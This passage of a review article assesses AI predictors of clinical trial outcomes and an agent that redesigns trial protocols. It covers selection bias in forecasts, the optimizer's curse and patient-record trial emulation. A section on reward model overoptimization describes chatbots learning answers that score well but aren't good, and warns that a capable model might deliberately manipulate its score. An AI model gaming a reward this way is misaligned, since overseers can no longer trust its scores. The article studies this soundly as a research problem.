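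Wang and colleagues also let o3-mini search the web for up to 25 rounds, reading only pages dated before the cutoff. It sometimes found useful material in unexpected sources, such as a patient's blog about a similar trial. Searching lowered its scores on the two-way questions in Winter and raised them in Summer, by at most four points in each case. Its Comparative Effect score in Summer rose from 60% to 93%, but a single question, the only one in the smallest category, was worth about 33 points. The run cost more than $1,000, and Wang and colleagues did not repeat it with GPT-5 or Opus 4.5.

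Opus 4.5's training data may include some of the Winter results it was supposed to predict, because they run to 31 August 2025, seven months past the Winter cutoff. Wang and colleagues write that it beat both o3-mini and GPT-5 on five of the six Winter measures (their table supports only four) but trailed both on four of six in Summer, when its training data gave it no such advantage.

Memory of the trial results would produce that pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence of memory. Opus 4.5's score on Endpoint questions fell by 22 points between the two seasons, but GPT-5's fell by 19, and Wang and colleagues do not list GPT-5 as contaminated. The Summer questions may have been harder for language models. Fezzi's direct tests of recall on cancer trials are a better reason to distrust scores on trials that ended before a model's training did.

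Live rounds would settle such doubts. Wang and colleagues scheduled the first leaderboard for 7 September 2026 and the next for the first week of December, but neither appears to be public as of 5 December. The newest scores are therefore those for Summer 2025. They come from models that are all at least a year old, and newer models may well do better.

### inClinico's 79%

Companies have been making dated forecasts for longer. The best-known figure comes from Insilico Medicine, an AI drug design company, which announced in 2023 that its predictor inClinico was 79% accurate. In *New AI tool InClinico predicts clinical trial outcomes with 79% accuracy*, Buntz (2023) interviewed the company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, who also co-wrote the research paper behind the figure.

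Insilico's inClinico model estimates the chance that a drug for a given disease will move from phase 2 to phase 3. Insilico trained it on 55,653 phase 2 trials, together with patents, grants, publications and biological data on diseases and drug targets (the molecules that drugs act on).

The company describes its tests as retrospective, quasi-prospective and prospective. A quasi-prospective test typically splits past trials by date, as Fu and colleagues did for HINT. A careful split keeps the later results from the model, but researchers can still see them and can tune the model or drop awkward trials. In a prospective test, nobody outside the trial can know the result when the prediction is made. inClinico's AUC of 0.88 comes from the quasi-prospective test, and the 79% from the prospective one.

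The 79% is based on 17 trials that had reported results by August 2022. No number of correct forecasts out of 17 gives 79% (13 would be 76% and 14 would be 82%), so perhaps some forecasts were excluded or counted in part. If inClinico got 13 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 50% to 93%.

Zhavoronkov says that about 60% of phase 2 trials fail, so predicting failure every time would be about 60% accurate on a typical sample. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 60% would get at least 13 of 17 right about 13% of the time. Zhavoronkov doesn't say how many of these 17 trials succeeded or who chose them, and both matter. If 12 of the 17 failed, for example, predicting failure every time would be 71% accurate.

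The choice of trials matters even more because inClinico covers only some of them. Zhavoronkov estimates that it can predict 20% to 25% of trials with meaningful accuracy, and he limits it to small-molecule drugs that are given alone and are the first to act on their target. Such limits are reasonable if a company decides which trials qualify before it sees the results.

Insilico's definition of success also leaves room for judgement. It combines the trial's efficacy and safety results, the sponsor's decision to start phase 3, and a momentary rise in the share price when the results came out. These can conflict, for example when a trial meets its endpoint but the shares fall because investors had hoped the drug would work better. The company also cites a virtual share portfolio, based on inClinico's forecasts, that returned 35% in nine months. Without a comparison with similar shares over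 the same period, that return is little evidence of accuracy.

According to Clinical Research News' *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem* (2023), the choice of target affects inClinico's phase 2 forecasts much more than the trial's design does. A redesign agent keeps the drug, and therefore the target, so skill at judging targets can't help it choose between protocols.

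### PROTOCOLS and the forecasts given to Reuters

*Prospectively validated disease-agnostic predictive medicine with hybrid AI* (Lovetrue and Lovetrue, 2022) presents a larger set of forecasts. In what they called the PROTOCOLS challenge, Lovetrue and Lovetrue, of the Swiss company Demiurge Technologies, predicted the outcomes of 265 phase 2 and phase 3 trials that were under way. By their cutoff date, 157 of the trials had reported results.

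Lovetrue and Lovetrue describe the predictor as an "augmented biological neural network", limited to a team of one, that spent eight years learning from more than 2,000 publications and databases. This seems to be a person. If so, the results show what one expert can do and are poor evidence about software that an agent could consult thousands of times.

The forecasts were right for 82.8% of the 157 trials. The published percentages imply that 91 trials succeeded, so predicting success every time would have been right for 58%. If Lovetrue and Lovetrue judged the outcomes fairly, the forecasts were a real improvement over that base rate, on a respectable number of trials.

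Their headline claim is much bigger, an 11.4-fold improvement that would lift the success rate of new drugs from 7.9% to 90.1%. But the two percentages measure different things. The 7.9% is the share of drugs entering phase 1 that eventually win approval, while the 90.1% is sensitivity, the share of successful trials that they had predicted would succeed. Predicting success for all 157 trials would give a sensitivity of 100% and, by the same calculation, a 12.7-fold improvement. A fairer comparison uses the 100 trials that they predicted would succeed, of which 82 did. That 82% success rate is 1.4 times the overall rate of 58%.

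The other 108 forecasts were still unresolved. Sponsors may be slower to publish failures, in which case the early results would overstate the accuracy of a forecaster who tends to predict success. Many of the resolved trials also addressed the same disease, with 46 of the 157 testing treatments for COVID-19.

In 2024 the same two people co-founded BioinvestGPT, a company in Copenhagen that simulates trials on virtual patients. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story from October 2026, the company gave Reuters its analyses of several prominent trials in July, before the results were known. Six of those trials had reported by October, and the company had predicted five correctly. One of the five correct predictions was that Novartis's del-desiran, a treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy, would miss its goal. The failure surprised investors, and Novartis's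 shares fell 11%.

Giving forecasts to a news agency is a good precaution, because the company can't rewrite them or quietly drop the wrong ones. But there were only six forecasts, and someone tossing a coin would get at least five right about 11% of the time. Several of the predictions, such as success for Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine, may also have matched what many analysts already expected.

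### Delphi's sealed records

Formation Bio, which buys and develops experimental drugs, uses a predictor called Delphi to help decide which ones to buy. The company's *Introducing Delphi* describes AI agents that gather evidence on a drug's target, its safety and earlier trials of similar drugs. Another agent combines the evidence into a probability that the drug's trial will meet its primary endpoint.

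The company stores each forecast in a time-stamped record that no one can change. When new evidence arrives, Delphi adds a new version and keeps the old one. This guards against hindsight, at least for people inside the company. Outsiders can't inspect the records, and Formation Bio hasn't published the full list of forecasts or an overall accuracy rate. It names one success, a phase 2 trial of abdakibart for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease. It also mentions an unnamed trial that Delphi predicted correctly and a case in which Delphi gave too little weight to evidence for a positive outcome.

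If the company keeps several versions of a forecast, it needs to decide which one counts before the result is known. Otherwise, if Delphi gave a trial a 45% chance of success in January and 65% in April, and the trial succeeded in May, the company could report either number.

Insilico, Lovetrue and Lovetrue, and Formation Bio each evaluated their own predictors and decided what to publish, though their figures may still be accurate.

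### What makes a dated forecast fair

Outsiders must be able to check the date of a forecast. In August 2026 researchers posted a preprint about a simulation of VESALIUS-CV, a large trial of the cholesterol drug evolocumab. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) reports that they had locked their model before the results came out and that it predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78. The trial found 0.75, meaning the drug cut the rate of heart attacks and similar events by about a quarter. The match is impressive, but the preprint contains both the forecast and the result, so readers have to take the order of events on trust. If the researchers had posted the forecast, or even just a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, before the results came out, anyone could have verified that the forecast came first.

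Dated forecasts can still mislead if the forecaster chooses which ones to show. A company that tossed coins to forecast six trials in each of ten diseases would have about a 69% chance of getting at least five of six right in one or more diseases, and could present that disease as its speciality. The remedy is to pick the trials by a rule, such as every phase 3 trial due to report next quarter, and to publish all the forecasts, including those still waiting for a result. CT Open handles this well because its organisers write the questions and decide which ones count.

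The forecaster also has to say in advance what would count as success, and someone else should judge whether it happened. Forecasts should be probabilities, scored with a measure such as the Brier score and compared with a forecast that always gives the base rate. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether an accuracy of 79% is excellent or mediocre.

A test needs about 180 trials to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a predictor that is right 70% of the time from a base rate of 60%. PROTOCOLS comes close to that, but inClinico, with 17 trials, falls far short. CT Open's 662 Superiority questions provide less evidence than 662 separate trials would, because the whole Summer set of 857 questions covers only 240 trials, and answers about the same trial tend to be correlated.

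### Every forecast was about a sponsor's own design

Together, these tests are reasonable evidence that some predictors can distinguish stronger trials from weaker ones before the results are public. That could help an investor or a company deciding which drug to buy. But every scored forecast was about a protocol that a sponsor had already chosen, and this skill may not carry over to protocols that an agent has edited to raise their predicted chance of success.

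CT Open hints at which parts of a protocol its simpler models use. Wang and colleagues shuffled one type of input at a time among the trials and measured how much the predictions got worse. For logistic regression, shuffling the endpoint descriptions lowered the F1 score by 0.042 and shuffling the comparator lowered it by 0.038, while shuffling the eligibility criteria lowered it by only 0.004. The random forest depended more on eligibility (0.013) but still most on the endpoint (0.025). So the models respond to things an agent can change. But they may have learned only that some endpoints are easier to meet than others, in which case an agent could raise predicted success by switching to an easy one.

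Many trials in CT Open have several endpoints, so the same data could be used to test whether a model can predict which endpoints a given trial will meet. This would be a sharper test because the drug and the patients would be the same for each endpoint, so spotting a promising drug would not improve the model's score. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison, and it would cover only changes of endpoint, not of dose or eligibility.

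Formation Bio's use of Delphi comes closest to how a redesign agent would use a predictor. The company uses it to score hypothetical trials of its own drugs, varying the disease, the design and how the trial would run, to find the most promising plan. If the company scores five designs and runs one, it can compare the forecast for that design with the result. It can't check whether Delphi ranked the five correctly, because the other four trials never take place.

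## Why optimising a design against a predictor can inflate the predicted gain

Every sponsor has the same problem as Formation Bio, because no past trial shows directly what an edit to its protocol would have done. A predictor learns how often past trials with similar protocols succeeded. It can estimate that rate accurately and still be wrong about how one trial's chances would change if the sponsor changed the protocol, which is the estimate a redesign tool needs.

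### Association and the effect of an edit

As an invented example, suppose a registry holds 1,000 finished trials. Half are in easier diseases, where 80% of trials succeed, and half in harder ones, where 40% do. Sponsors usually write loose eligibility criteria for trials in the easier diseases and strict criteria for those in the harder ones, but the criteria don't affect whether a trial succeeds.

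| Successful trials | Easier diseases | Harder diseases | All diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose criteria | 320 of 400 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |
| Strict criteria | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |

Suppose 72% of trials with loose eligibility criteria succeed, compared with 48% of those with strict criteria, but the criteria themselves don't affect success. A predictor that uses only the criteria and outputs these rates is perfectly calibrated. If an agent then loosens the strict criteria of a trial in a harder disease, the predicted gain (Δp) is 24 percentage points, but the trial's real chance of success stays at 40%.

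ClinicalReTrial's classifiers also take the disease as an input, so they could learn that the criteria don't matter in this example. But this only works if the inputs capture whatever makes some trials easier than others. A disease code doesn't record how ill the patients were or how well the drug did in earlier trials, and sponsors may consider both when they write criteria.

Even a predictor with all the relevant inputs can attribute an effect to the wrong one. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, analyse a model with two inputs that almost always move together, only one of which affects the outcome. They fit it with ridge regression, a standard method that penalises one large weight more than several small ones, so the effect is split evenly between the two inputs. Forecasts for ordinary cases are still accurate because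 the two weights add up to the right total. The error appears only when someone edits a design in a way that changes one input without the other.

In the registry example, suppose nearly every easier disease was paired with loose criteria and nearly every harder one with strict criteria. A model of this kind could attribute 20 points of the 40-point gap to the disease and 20 to the criteria. It would then predict that loosening the criteria adds 20 points. Boosted trees, which ClinicalReTrial uses, don't divide the gap in exactly this way, but Bastani and colleagues argue that the limits that stop them overfitting can also bias their predictions.

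### The best of many noisy scores

Even if the predictor has no such bias and its errors average zero, the highest score among the candidates will still be too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse.

Write gᵢ for the true gain of candidate i and ĝᵢ = gᵢ + εᵢ for its predicted gain, where the error εᵢ is zero on average. The agent picks the candidate with the highest predicted gain, i*. Averaging over the possible errors,

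E[ĝ of i*] = E[max ĝᵢ] ≥ max gᵢ ≥ E[g of i*]

The first inequality holds because the highest score is at least the score of the truly best candidate, and that score equals the candidate's true gain on average. The second holds because the chosen candidate's true gain cannot exceed that of the best one. The predicted gain of the chosen redesign is therefore too high on average, unless the errors never affect which candidate scores highest. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive the same result from Jensen's inequality and relate it to overfitting.

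The overestimate is larger when the candidates' true values are closer together. When three options of equal value are each estimated with an error whose standard deviation is 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated, in a correction to their paper, that the overestimate falls to 0.54 if the true values of neighbouring options differ by 1, and to 0.07 if they differ by 3. Redesigns of one protocol share a drug, a disease and most of their text, so their true chances of success are probably close together, which would put the overestimate near the top of this range.

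It also grows with the number of candidates. If N candidates are all worthless and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

expected top gain = σ · m_N

where m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) writes the overestimate in the same form. With σ at 2.29 percentage points, it comes to:

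| Worthless candidates | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected top gain (points) | 0 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 7.4 |

The last figure equals ClinicalReTrial's mean gain only because this illustration uses an error spread of 2.29 points, so it is not an estimate for ClinicalReTrial. Nobody has measured the errors in ClinicalReTrial's predicted gains, and those errors are unlikely to be independent because many candidates contain the same edits.

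The predicted gain can still be inflated when redesigns share edits. Suppose an agent has ten worthless edits, whose effects on the score add up and whose errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1.86 points. If it keeps only the edits with a positive score, the combined redesign's predicted gain will also average 7.4 points. Testing the agent on 60 trials doesn't remove the inflation, because the gain for each trial is the highest the agent found, so the average is also an overestimate.

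ClinicalReTrial scores every combination of edits when there are fewer than 1,000, and otherwise builds combinations step by step, keeping the eight best at each step. Xing and colleagues treat a rise of more than 3 points as a sign of a better design. With the error spread in the table, the best of seven candidates with no real improvement would, on average, show a rise of more than 3 points.

In Xing and colleagues' latest tests on all 60 trials, a plain GPT-4o model gained 2.7 points, ClinicalReTrial without its pool of reusable edits gained 4.9, and the full system gained 7.4. They conclude that each part of the system contributes to better redesigns. But the pool gives the search more combinations to try, so it would raise the top score even if none of the edits worked.

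The agent may still pick the right redesign when the predicted gain is inflated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that a decision can be the best one available even if the estimate of its value is too optimistic. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which covers randomised experiments, distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimated and true values from the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option. A sponsor deciding whether a rerun is worth paying for needs to know the first gap, because it concerns the redesign the sponsor would run.

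### How search moves away from the training data

The calculations so far assume that the predictor's errors are as small for redesigns as for ordinary protocols. The errors for redesigns may be much larger, because an agent searching for high scores can produce designs that resemble few of the trials in the predictor's training data.

Calibration on ordinary trials gives little protection against inflated gains. Suppose a predictor gives 1,000 protocols an 80% chance of success, and 800 succeed. Twenty of the protocols have unusual combinations of criteria, and only 10 of those succeed. The predictor is perfectly calibrated at 80%, and the total doesn't show its error on the unusual protocols. An agent that discovers such combinations raise a score from 70% to 80% may produce hundreds of redesigns like those 20, and half of them will fail.

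Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a single setting runs from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises steadily with the setting until just before the end, then drops to zero. A drug dose would behave this way if its benefit vanished when it became toxic. A straight line fits almost all of the data well, and since it keeps rising, the optimiser chooses a setting of 1. If the drop starts at 0.95, the line predicts 97.5% of the best possible outcome at that setting, but the true outcome is zero. More data wouldn't help, because a straight line can't represent the drop.

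They also ran a more realistic simulation, based on matching refugees to 43 American locations to improve their chances of finding work. They built it so that no matching could raise the overall employment rate. Then they trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to choose locations for 1,000 more and estimate the benefit. The estimated gains were around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Gradient-boosted trees were the most biased in this simulation, but in other versions the simpler models did worse.

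Predicted gains can be badly inflated even when the changes do some good, and a false gain in a simulation doesn't show that a real gain is false. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind a real refugee-matching algorithm, who then produced new estimates without using a model to fill in missing outcomes. The new estimates supported a benefit.

Medical predictors often lose calibration on new groups of patients, even when no one is optimising against them. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied people who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. The more a new hospital's patients differed from those in the training data, the worse the calibration tended to be (rank correlations of 0.61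 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy). A model can therefore pass a test at one outside hospital because the patients there resemble those in the training data, and fail at another.

A small test on kidney disease gave a more drastic result. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models that ranked patients perfectly on data like their training data and had calibration errors of at most 2 percentage points after correction. On 97 patients from another hospital, their AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and their probabilities were off by 68 to 76 percentage points on average. The test was unusually hard, since the second data set lacked seven of the 24 inputs and had far fewer people with the disease. Still, a user could not have foreseen the failure from the original test results.

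An agent's redesigns could differ from the training trials in wording as well as content, because a language model writes the new criteria and people wrote most of the old ones. Xing and colleagues argue that the agent's memory can't lead it to exploit quirks of the predictor, because the memory only shifts effort between broad categories of edits and every edit must pass a separate safety check. That check should catch some harmful edits, but it would let through a harmless edit that only raises the score.

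### Experiments in which researchers could check the true score

Researchers can check the true score of every candidate answer from a language model, which they can't do for every candidate trial design. The best-known experiment is OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models. These models predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots, which sometimes learn to produce answers that score well but aren't good.

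Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and measured how the large model's scores changed. One method, best-of-n, has a language model write n answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest, which closely resembles how ClinicalReTrial chooses a redesign. The other, reinforcement learning, adjusts the language model itself to raise the smaller model's score.

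The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the true score fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, most of the gain comes by n = 10, where the true score reaches 0.90. The score peaks at 1.25 at about n = 1,400, and further search lowers it to 1.16 by n = 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

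Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the fall came mostly from answers moving outside the range on which the small models had trained. For example, longer answers might be better within the training data but not beyond a certain length. They also describe the problem from the registry example, in which length is correlated with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the small model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score would always mean a higher true score on average, though the true gain would be smaller than the measured one.

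Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gap between predicted and true scores was almost the same when they used a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to replace GPT-4o-mini with a stronger editor. But the researchers tried only two sizes, and they warn that a much more capable model might deliberately manipulate the score.

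In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found similar curves for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these curves, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation extra data can support. Their true scores came from a model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the largest possible true gain is roughly

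σ√(2 · min{K, ln(pM)})

where σ is the spread of true scores among the candidates, K is the amount of optimisation (the square of d above), M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds ln(pM), more search can't increase the true gain.

In the experiments, the best true gain grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. The formula fitted slightly better than ln M, but for the smallest reward models the two fits were statistically indistinguishable, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact curve.

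If something similar holds for trials, collecting more registry records would allow only a little more optimisation. ClinicalReTrial has 20,769 trials across all diseases, and only a small share are relevant to any one protocol. But trial outcomes are not comparisons between two answers, so we can't use these numbers to decide when ClinicalReTrial's search should stop.

Experiments on physical designs are closer to trial redesign in one respect, because the optimiser has a fixed set of old designs and can't test new ones. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) built *Design-Bench*, a set of such problems that includes choosing DNA sequences that bind strongly to a protein, materials that superconduct at high temperatures and body shapes for simulated robots. They warn that simply maximising a learned score generally doesn't work, because it produces unfamiliar designs that the model wrongly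 scores highly. They could check any of the short DNA sequences against a complete set of measurements, and they tested the robot designs in a simulator. The "true" scores for the superconductors came from another trained model, so those results are less certain.

*Design-Bench* also supports the case for redesign, because on many of its problems existing methods found designs better than any in their training data. This can happen when the parts of a design contribute separately, so that an optimiser can combine the best part of one old design with the best part of another. A redesign agent might likewise combine one trial's dose with another's eligibility criteria. But the parts of a trial often interact. For example, a dose that is safe for one trial's patients may be dangerous for patients who meet another trial's criteria.

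### Re-scoring the redesigns with HINT

Xing and colleagues tested whether ClinicalReTrial's gains depend on its own predictor. They rescored the 60 finished redesigns with HINT, the early predictor from Fu and colleagues, which the agent had never used. The ROC-AUCs in the last column come from their separate test of how well HINT distinguishes successful trials from each kind of failure.

| Failure mode | HINT score before | HINT score after | Gain by HINT | Gain by ClinicalReTrial's predictor | HINT's ROC-AUC |
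|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 0.539 | 0.645 | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.534 |
| Safety | 0.862 | 0.878 | 0.017 | 0.061 | 0.513 |
| Efficacy | 0.334 | 0.415 | 0.081 | 0.058 | 0.559 |
| All | 0.578 | 0.646 | 0.068 | 0.074 | – |

HINT's scores rose for at least three quarters of the redesigns in each failure mode, which is the best evidence Xing and colleagues have against the optimizer's curse. If the 7.4-point gain had come entirely from random errors in their own boosted-tree predictor, a second predictor with unrelated errors should have shown no gain on average. HINT showed a gain of 6.8 points, so random errors specific to the boosted trees are unlikely to explain most of the result.

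The two predictors could still share an error because both use eligibility text, molecular structures and disease codes, and both were trained on past trials. In the registry example, all separately trained predictors that used only the criteria would predict the same gain of 24 points, and all would be wrong. Bastani and colleagues likewise found that training a separate model to evaluate the decisions doesn't remove biases that both models have. Xing and colleagues acknowledge the shared inputs and describe the result as support for the direction of the gains, not proof that patients or sponsors would benefit.

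HINT also predicts these failures poorly. Its ROC-AUC for safety is indistinguishable from guessing, and its other two scores are not much better. Its agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the redesigns are better, though it does show that both predictors respond to something in them.

HINT's probabilities are also poorly calibrated. It gave the failed efficacy trials an average success probability of 33% and, with a ROC-AUC of 0.559, probably gave successful trials only slightly more, yet 82% of the trials in that comparison succeeded. For enrolment, where HINT's ROC-AUC was 0.534, a calibrated predictor would typically stay within about 3 points of the overall success rate, if its scores were roughly normally distributed. HINT's average rise for the enrolment redesigns was 10.6 points. Its close match with ClinicalReTrial's 10.3 is therefore probably a coincidence of scale and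 doesn't confirm the size of the gain.

For safety, HINT predicted barely a quarter of the gain that ClinicalReTrial's own predictor did. Xing and colleagues suggest that HINT's scores were already near the top of their range. That may explain part of the difference, but the gap remains when the gains are measured in odds, which largely removes the ceiling. The redesigns raised the average predicted odds of success by about 52% with ClinicalReTrial's predictor, from 3.8 to 5.7, and by about 15% with HINT, from 6.2 to 7.2. Since HINT can't identify safety failures, its smaller gain is not good evidence against the redesigns either.

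### Ways to reduce the inflation

One remedy is to score each redesign with several predictors and distrust gains they disagree on. For example, an agent could rank redesigns by the average gain minus the standard deviation. If five predictors give one redesign gains of 9, 8, 7, 1 and 0 points, its average is 5 but its adjusted gain is 1.3. Another redesign with gains of 4, 4, 5, 5 and 4 has a lower average, 4.4, but a higher adjusted gain, 3.9. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation in language models, including a 2023 paper in which Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members make, such as the one in the registry example.

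Another approach is to penalise redesigns that differ too much from past trials. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) builds this caution into the predictor by training it not to overestimate unfamiliar designs near its data. But Trabucco and colleagues point out that the best designs are often unfamiliar too, so a strong penalty rules out some real improvements.

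Penalties don't always work as intended. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton penalised language models for moving away from their starting point, the models got higher predicted scores at any given distance, but not higher true scores. The penalty worked much like stopping the optimisation early, though they caution that other settings might have given a different result. A penalty for unfamiliarity also doesn't correct mistaken associations. In the registry example, loosening the criteria makes the protocol look like hundreds of past trials, so the change would incur almost no penalty.

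A third approach, which Smith and Winkler recommend, is to shrink predicted gains towards what one would expect before seeing the score. If true gains average zero and both they and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate is

corrected gain = predicted gain × V_true / (V_true + V_error)

where V_true is the variance of the true gains and V_error is the variance of the errors. Applying this to every candidate before choosing one removes the optimizer's curse on average, provided that the two variances are right. It can also change the choice. Suppose true gains have a standard deviation of 2 points. A predicted gain of 8 with an error spread of 4 shrinks to 1.6, while a gain of 6 with an error spread of 1 shrinks only to 4.8.

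The correction depends heavily on how much true gains vary. With a predicted gain of 7.4 points and an error spread of 2.29, the corrected gain is 6.1 points if true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, but only 1.2 if the standard deviation is 1 point. Nobody knows which standard deviation is closer for trial redesigns, because estimating it requires some measurement of what edits really do.

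Bastani and colleagues prefer to evaluate a model's decisions using real outcomes from past cases in which the actual decision matched the model's. This method works best when the past decisions were made at random with known probabilities. Sponsors don't choose protocols at random, so the trial registry doesn't contain that kind of data.

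## Eligibility changes tested on patient records and in real trials

Hospitals and insurers record what happened to each patient, which the trial registry doesn't. Their records also cover many people whom trials turned away, so researchers can use them to estimate what a trial would have found with different entry rules. This method, called trial emulation, estimates a treatment's effect from patients' outcomes, whereas an outcome predictor such as ClinicalReTrial's scores the text of the protocol.

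### Building a trial from records

An emulation starts with the protocol of a real trial or of one the researchers would like to run. They search the records for patients who met its eligibility criteria on the day they started the drug or the comparator, then follow both groups from that day. The result is often a hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event such as death in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so 0.8 means the rate was 20% lower in the treated group.

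The day from which researchers start counting survival can greatly affect the result. If they count from diagnosis and put everyone who ever took the drug in the treated group, nobody in that group can have died before the first dose, and the drug will seem to have kept them alive. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish emulation of IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. The emulation agreed with the trial, while analyses that made this kind of timing mistake pointed in the opposite direction.

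The other difficulty is that doctors decide who gets which drug. To account for this, researchers often estimate each patient's probability of receiving the drug, called a propensity score, from their age, illnesses and previous treatments. They then match treated patients to untreated ones with nearly the same score.

Matching greatly changed the estimated effect of liraglutide, the diabetes drug in one of ClinicalReTrial's case studies. The LEADER trial found a hazard ratio of 0.87 for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, emulated that trial using US insurance claims. Their estimate was 0.57 before matching, a much larger benefit than the trial found, and 0.82 after. But matching balances only what the records contain or what correlates with it, so a difference that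 doctors noticed but didn't record can still distort the result.

Emulating a trial on patient records avoids one weakness of text-based scoring, because two wordings of the same eligibility rule select the same patients and give the same result. Adding a criterion that excludes nobody doesn't change the result either.

Trial emulation also has limits that a predictor doesn't. Researchers can emulate a trial only if enough patients have already taken the drug in ordinary care, so the method could not have helped Bausch & Lomb with mapracorat, which was still experimental. Researchers can also use records to count how many people would qualify under a looser rule, but not how many would agree to join.

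### Trial Pathfinder

*A conversation with James Zou* (Siranosian, 2022) describes Trial Pathfinder as open-source software that estimates the survival hazard ratio in patient groups defined by different eligibility criteria. Liu, Zou and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2021. They used electronic records of about 61,000 Americans with advanced non-small cell lung cancer to emulate completed trials of treatments for that disease.

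*Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments would have met the trials' original eligibility criteria.

To find out which criteria mattered, Liu and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* defines a criterion's Shapley value as the average change in the hazard ratio from adding it, taken over all combinations of the other criteria. For criterion i out of n,

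φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [HR(S with i) − HR(S)]

where S runs over every set of criteria that leaves out i, |S| is the number of criteria in the set, and HR(S) is the emulated hazard ratio when only the criteria in S apply.

Take an invented trial with two criteria, normal liver tests and no cancer in the brain.

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Liver tests only | 0.82 |
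| Brain only | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.78 |

Adding the liver rule raises the hazard ratio by 0.02 without the brain rule and by 0.04 with it, so its Shapley value is +0.03. Adding the brain rule lowers the ratio by 0.06 without the liver rule and by 0.04 with it, so its value is −0.05. The values sum to −0.02, the difference between applying both rules and applying neither. A sponsor who trusted these numbers would drop the liver rule, which would admit more patients and improve the hazard ratio from 0.78 to 0.74.

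Liu and colleagues also found in the real data that many common exclusions based on laboratory tests barely affected the hazard ratio. When they loosened criteria according to the data, the number of eligible patients more than doubled on average, and the hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.05. Their abstract and *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* both report a fall, but *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* reports a rise of 0.05, which would mean that the looser trials showed slightly less benefit.

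A fall of 0.05 would be valuable if it were real. A trial needs roughly

deaths = 31.4 / (ln HR)²

to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result with two equal groups. At a hazard ratio of 0.80, that is about 630 deaths. At 0.75, it is about 380.

The difference between the hazard ratios is also small compared with its likely error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strict criteria leave 200 deaths in the records and the loose ones leave 400. The estimated difference then has a standard error of about 0.08, even after accounting for the overlap between the groups. Averaging over several trials reduces the error, but by less than usual if the trials draw on the same patients. The optimizer's curse also applies if researchers use the same records to pick the criteria and to measure the improvement.

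The increase in eligible patients is a more reliable result, because it comes mainly from counting who meets each rule. An agent trying to fix an enrolment failure could use such counts directly, but ClinicalReTrial's predictor has no comparable data.

### Patients who may benefit less

Later work on the same kind of data complicates the case for loosening criteria. Friends of Cancer Research describes TrialTranslator, a platform from Parikh and colleagues that emulated the eligibility criteria of 11 major trials in lung, breast, prostate and bowel cancer. Parikh's team used machine learning to sort patients by risk and emulated each trial within each risk group.

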